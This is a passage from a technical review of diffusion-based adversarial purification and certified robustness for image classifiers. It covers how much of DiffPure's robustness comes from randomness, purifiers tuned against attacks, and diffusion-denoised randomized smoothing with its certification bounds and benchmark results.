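Researchers agree that randomness accounts for much of DiffPure's measured robustness. Liu and colleagues tested this by revealing different parts of the noise to the attacker. When the reverse process was deterministic, an attacker who knew the initial noise could remove almost all robustness. When the reverse process was random, DiffPure kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both the initial noise and the noise used in the reverse process. They concluded that randomness is the main source of protection, and that the purifier can be weak at removing attacks.

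Liu and Wei go further and describe the protection from randomness as gradient masking, meaning that the defence hides useful gradients without removing the weakness. In their tests, accuracy was 71.9% against an ordinary attack and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random draws, and they attribute the 48-point difference to masking. Much of DiffPure's reported robustness disappeared once attackers computed better gradients and averaged them, which supports their suspicion. Randomness is also a poor defence if an attacker can learn the seed of the random number generator or submit an image repeatedly. An attacker who finds an alteration that works on nearly every draw does not need to know the draws.

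They also found that attacks are more successful the closer their direction is to the best one for the draws in use, and they predict that better attacks will continue this trend. But none of the attacks they made without knowing the draws had a similarity to the best direction above about 0.2, and the simple model above suggests that averaging could raise it only to about 0.28.

The argument that randomness is a real defence starts from that limit. A defender can keep the draws secret, so an attacker must find one alteration that works on many of them, which can be impossible even with perfect gradients. Li and colleagues' attack got no stronger when they doubled its iterations or draws. The 39.5% accuracy under voting also supports this argument, since a vote over ten copies removes much of the luck of a single draw. Randomness also increases the computation an attack needs. Liu and colleagues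 needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to run their strongest attack on 1,024 ImageNet images.

"Gradient masking" describes the fall from 71% to 46% well, because better calculations found attacks that had existed all along. It is a less convincing explanation of the gap between 46% and the results with known draws. None of these studies closed that gap within the usual budget when the attacker had one attempt and the draws were secret. The randomness helps an attacker who has many attempts, because each new draw is another chance of an error.

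### Purifiers trained or tuned against attacks

Several groups have responded by making the purifier better at removing adversarial perturbations, so that it depends less on randomness. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on images containing both Gaussian noise and perturbations that mislead a classifier, after reshaping the perturbations to look more like Gaussian noise. DiffPure's accuracy under their stronger attack rose from 48.9% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.3% to 35.8% on ImageNet. The fine-tuned models also did better when the attacker knew the random draws. However, fine-tuning made the CIFAR-10 model whose image quality they measured a worse generator, raising its FID from 3.2 to 5.2.

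ADBM, the bridge model that Li and colleagues trained to turn noised attacked images into clean ones, removes the attack gradually. Its training images contain the full attack at the purifier's starting noise level and a smaller share at each lower level, until none remains. The network learns to predict the Gaussian noise and a matching share of the attack. Developers can train it by fine-tuning an existing diffusion model, and its accuracy on unattacked images stays close to DiffPure's. Robust accuracy rises by a modest 4.4 points on average, and the purifier now needs examples of attacks for training. Li and colleagues report that it still handles unseen kinds of attack much better than adversarial training does.

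TARO, the purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, changes the image by optimization instead of running the reverse process once. At each step it adds two or more levels of noise to the current image and denoises each version. With two levels, it then moves the image towards

u_coarse + γ·(u_fine − u_coarse)

where u_coarse is the result from the higher noise level and u_fine the result from the lower one. The coarse result contains less of the attack, and the fine result keeps more of the detail that the classifier needs. Values of γ above 1 exaggerate the difference between them. On CIFAR-10, TARO with two noise levels kept 88.3% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack that used approximate gradients. It was weaker against ℓ2 attacks, at 69.2%, unless Wesego and Rooshenas added a term that makes the denoised versions agree, which raised accuracy to 89.0%.

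In another test, a version of TARO had 90.1% accuracy against the smooth alterations from *DiffBreak*, while DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both had 0%. The test used only 64 images, and the results were averaged over three trials. This version of TARO includes a model of adversarial perturbations trained on generated attacks, so the result does not show that a diffusion model trained only on clean images can resist smooth alterations. An earlier purifier with such a perturbation model, but without TARO's multiple noise levels, reached 85.4%, and with so few images the difference between the two may be due to chance.

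TARO's results also depend on how fully the attack accounts for the optimization. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the whole process on 128 images, accuracy was 71.1% without the perturbation model and 87.5% with it. They found a much larger effect in CLIPure, another optimization-based purifier. Its developers had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions, but their attack had treated part of each optimization step as a constant. When the attack used the complete gradient, the accuracy of both versions was 0%.

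## Guarantees from noising, denoising and voting

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot prove that it is strong, because a better attack may succeed. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by taking a majority vote over the classifier's labels for many noisy copies of the input. A theorem then gives a distance within which no alteration to the input can change the winning label. The theorem still applies if a diffusion model denoises each copy before the classifier labels it, which makes the procedure a form of purification.

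### How far a majority vote holds

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier gives an image x the label that f most often gives to x + σε, where ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise. Let p_A be the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

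The proof relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies before and after an attack. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the distribution moves by r too, but the old and new distributions still share most of their probability when r is small compared with σ. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) sets out, a label with probability p before the move has a probability after it of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The winning label cannot change until its lower bound meets the runner-up's upper bound, and R is the value of r at which they meet.

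For example, suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. At that distance both bounds equal 0.5.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender classifies N noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p_A, usually with 99.9% confidence. Even if N is 10,000 and every copy receives the same label, the lower bound is only 0.9993, which limits the radius R to about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

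### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply if the classifier trained only on clean images. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, therefore puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model for this, without retraining anything:

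1. Choose σ and find the diffusion time t at which (1−α_t)/α_t = σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t, so that it matches the network's training inputs at level t.
3. Run the network once and compute its estimate of the average clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, take the majority label and compute R.

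In this section, σ and R are measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The diffusion model scales pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles both, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 in step 1. That gives α_t = 0.5, which the schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches after about 260 of its 1,000 steps. Even the lightest noise that Carlini and colleagues used is heavier than DiffPure's on CIFAR-10.

They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy, which is the share of images with a correct majority label and a radius at least as large as the one shown.

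| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result. At radius 3, the method's 13.1% was well below the 23.4% of the best classifier trained specially for noisy images. The zeros follow from the limit of 3.2σ. To certify a radius of 3 at σ = 1, the defender must show that at least 99.87% of noisy copies receive the winning label, and few images are that easy to recognize under heavy noise.

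### Why the certificate does not need an accurate model

The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier together as f and assumes nothing about either. The certificate holds even if the learned score is wrong, the outputs are unlike any real photograph, and the attack is plausible under p, so it does not depend on premise 1.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and names the same class 75% of the time. It would be useless, yet it would receive a certificate for every image. A better model of the data can make the majority label correct more often and can enlarge the radius by increasing p_A, but it does not make the certificate more valid.

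Smoothing also deals with rare failures, which the convergence theorems don't rule out. The defender measures how often the system fails on noisy copies of the actual input instead of relying on an average over p. Suppose it fails on one in a million such copies of a clean image. With σ = 0.25, an alteration of length 0.5 shifts the copies by two standard deviations, and the bound above limits the failure rate on the altered image to about 0.3%. A full-budget ℓ∞ attack on DiffPure shifts them by about ten standard deviations, and the same bound allows failure almost every time. Smoothing can give a guarantee because it covers only alterations that are short compared with the noise.

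Even a perfect model of p can produce certificates for wrong labels. In the earlier example, with 10% of the data at −1 and 90% at +1, a denoiser that returns the most probable value at σ = 1 returns +1 whenever the noisy input exceeds −1.10. An unfamiliar input at 0 exceeds this threshold in 86% of noisy copies, so it receives the label +1 with a certified radius of 1.10. An unaltered −1 also becomes +1 in 54% of noisy copies, which certifies the wrong label within a radius of 0.10.

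A certificate does not show whether somebody has already altered the image either. Cullen and colleagues point out that it measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and an attacked image can have a certificate for its wrong label. The original image is only guaranteed to have received the same label if the alteration is shorter than the attacked image's certified radius. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search.

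### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognized images better after one denoising step than after the full random reverse process. The single step produced blurry but mostly faithful images, while the full process produced sharper images with invented detail, and some of these images showed a different object. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that every later step adds fresh noise that can only destroy some of it.

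The vote depends on whether the classifier receives a posterior mean or a posterior sample. Suppose that for each noisy copy of an image, 80% of the posterior lies in the right class and 20% in one other class. A random sample is then right 80% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.42 at σ = 0.5. If the posterior mean looks more like the right class than the other, a classifier that receives the mean is right almost every time, and the radius is much larger.

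The randomness seems to hurt accuracy more than the number of steps does. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that evaluates the network 35 times. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1, it gave 54.0% accuracy with a transformer classifier, compared with 50.8% for one step. With a convolutional classifier the gap was wider, 53.8% to 35.8%, perhaps because blur harms that classifier more.

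DensePure keeps the random sampler and uses majority voting to reduce the effect of its randomness. For each noisy copy, Xiao and colleagues run a ten-step reverse process 40 times, classify the 40 results and count the majority label as that copy's vote. In the example above, even five runs would raise the chance of a correct vote from 80% to 94% and the radius from 0.42 to 0.79. But if only 40% of the posterior were in the right class, five runs would lower the chance of a correct vote from 40% to 32%.

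On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues report 77.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 25.8% at radius 3. Their own run of the one-step method gave 74.0% and 19.0%. The advantage was larger with a convolutional classifier, where their method reached 61% at radius 0.75 and the one-step method reached 48%.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit with fewer runs in a separate comparison on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 62.0% for one-step denoising, 57.6% for DensePure with one run and 61.6% for DensePure with five. At σ = 2, the figures were 26.8%, 25.6% and 31.2%. Going from one run to five also slightly lowered ordinary accuracy at σ = 1.5 and 2. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to the effect the example suggests, that voting strengthens the right label on easy images but can entrench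 a wrong one on hard images.

### Certified accuracy since 2022

More recent work mostly adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the one-step output as the clean image plus σ times the error in the network's noise estimate. During training, they adjust the noise so that the denoised image misleads the classifier as much as possible, then train the classifier to label that image correctly. For comparison, the method of Jang and colleagues discards denoised copies that have lost their class.

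| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their figures have standard errors of four to five points and are indistinguishable from DensePure's. The highest certified accuracies in the table have therefore hardly changed since 2022. The computation required has fallen a great deal, however, because the 2025 method needs one denoising step per noisy copy, while DensePure needs 400.

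In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network, with no separate denoiser, to give a clean image and its noisy versions similar representations. They then train it to classify them. Their method beat that of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet by 5.3% on average and needed about 85 times less compute to run. A classifier can therefore have strong certificates without a model that generates images.

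σ can also be chosen separately for each input, since light noise works better for small radii and heavy noise for large ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate still holds if the chosen σ is the same throughout the certified region, and uses a second smoothed network to certify that choice. On ImageNet, this beat an earlier adaptive method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But in the paper's table, the original method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better still over that range, with 64.4% against 60.6% at radius 0.5.

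### Computing time, other attacks and other tasks

Certification requires thousands of classifications per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, even without a diffusion model. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one-step denoised smoothing with 10,000 copies. Lei and colleagues report that certifying one ImageNet image with DensePure can take 52 minutes.

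The guarantee is also statistical, so a certificate may be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% but argues that even this is too high where security is critical. At that rate, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be false. Using more copies lowers the rate but takes longer.

A certificate from Gaussian smoothing covers only perturbations up to a certain ℓ2 length, which makes it weak against the usual ℓ∞ attacks. When Sun and colleagues ran the method of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, only 7.3% of images had both a correct label and a radius of at least 1.75, just over the length of a full 8/255 perturbation. In uncertified tests at this budget, DiffPure classified about 46% of images correctly, but that is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, a full 4/255 perturbation has a length of about 6.1,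 twice the largest radius in the table. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, moving a sharp edge sideways by one pixel produces a change of length 9.8. Cullen and colleagues also note that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

The radius formula applies to a vote between labels. Researchers have begun to extend certificates to other outputs, such as numerical predictions, but the denoising itself can damage those outputs. Belousov and colleagues found such damage with noise of about σ = 1, the heaviest level that Carlini and colleagues used. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the score for finding photographs of the same building fell from 88.9 to 66.5, and the score for outlining objects fell from 76.9 to 63.2.
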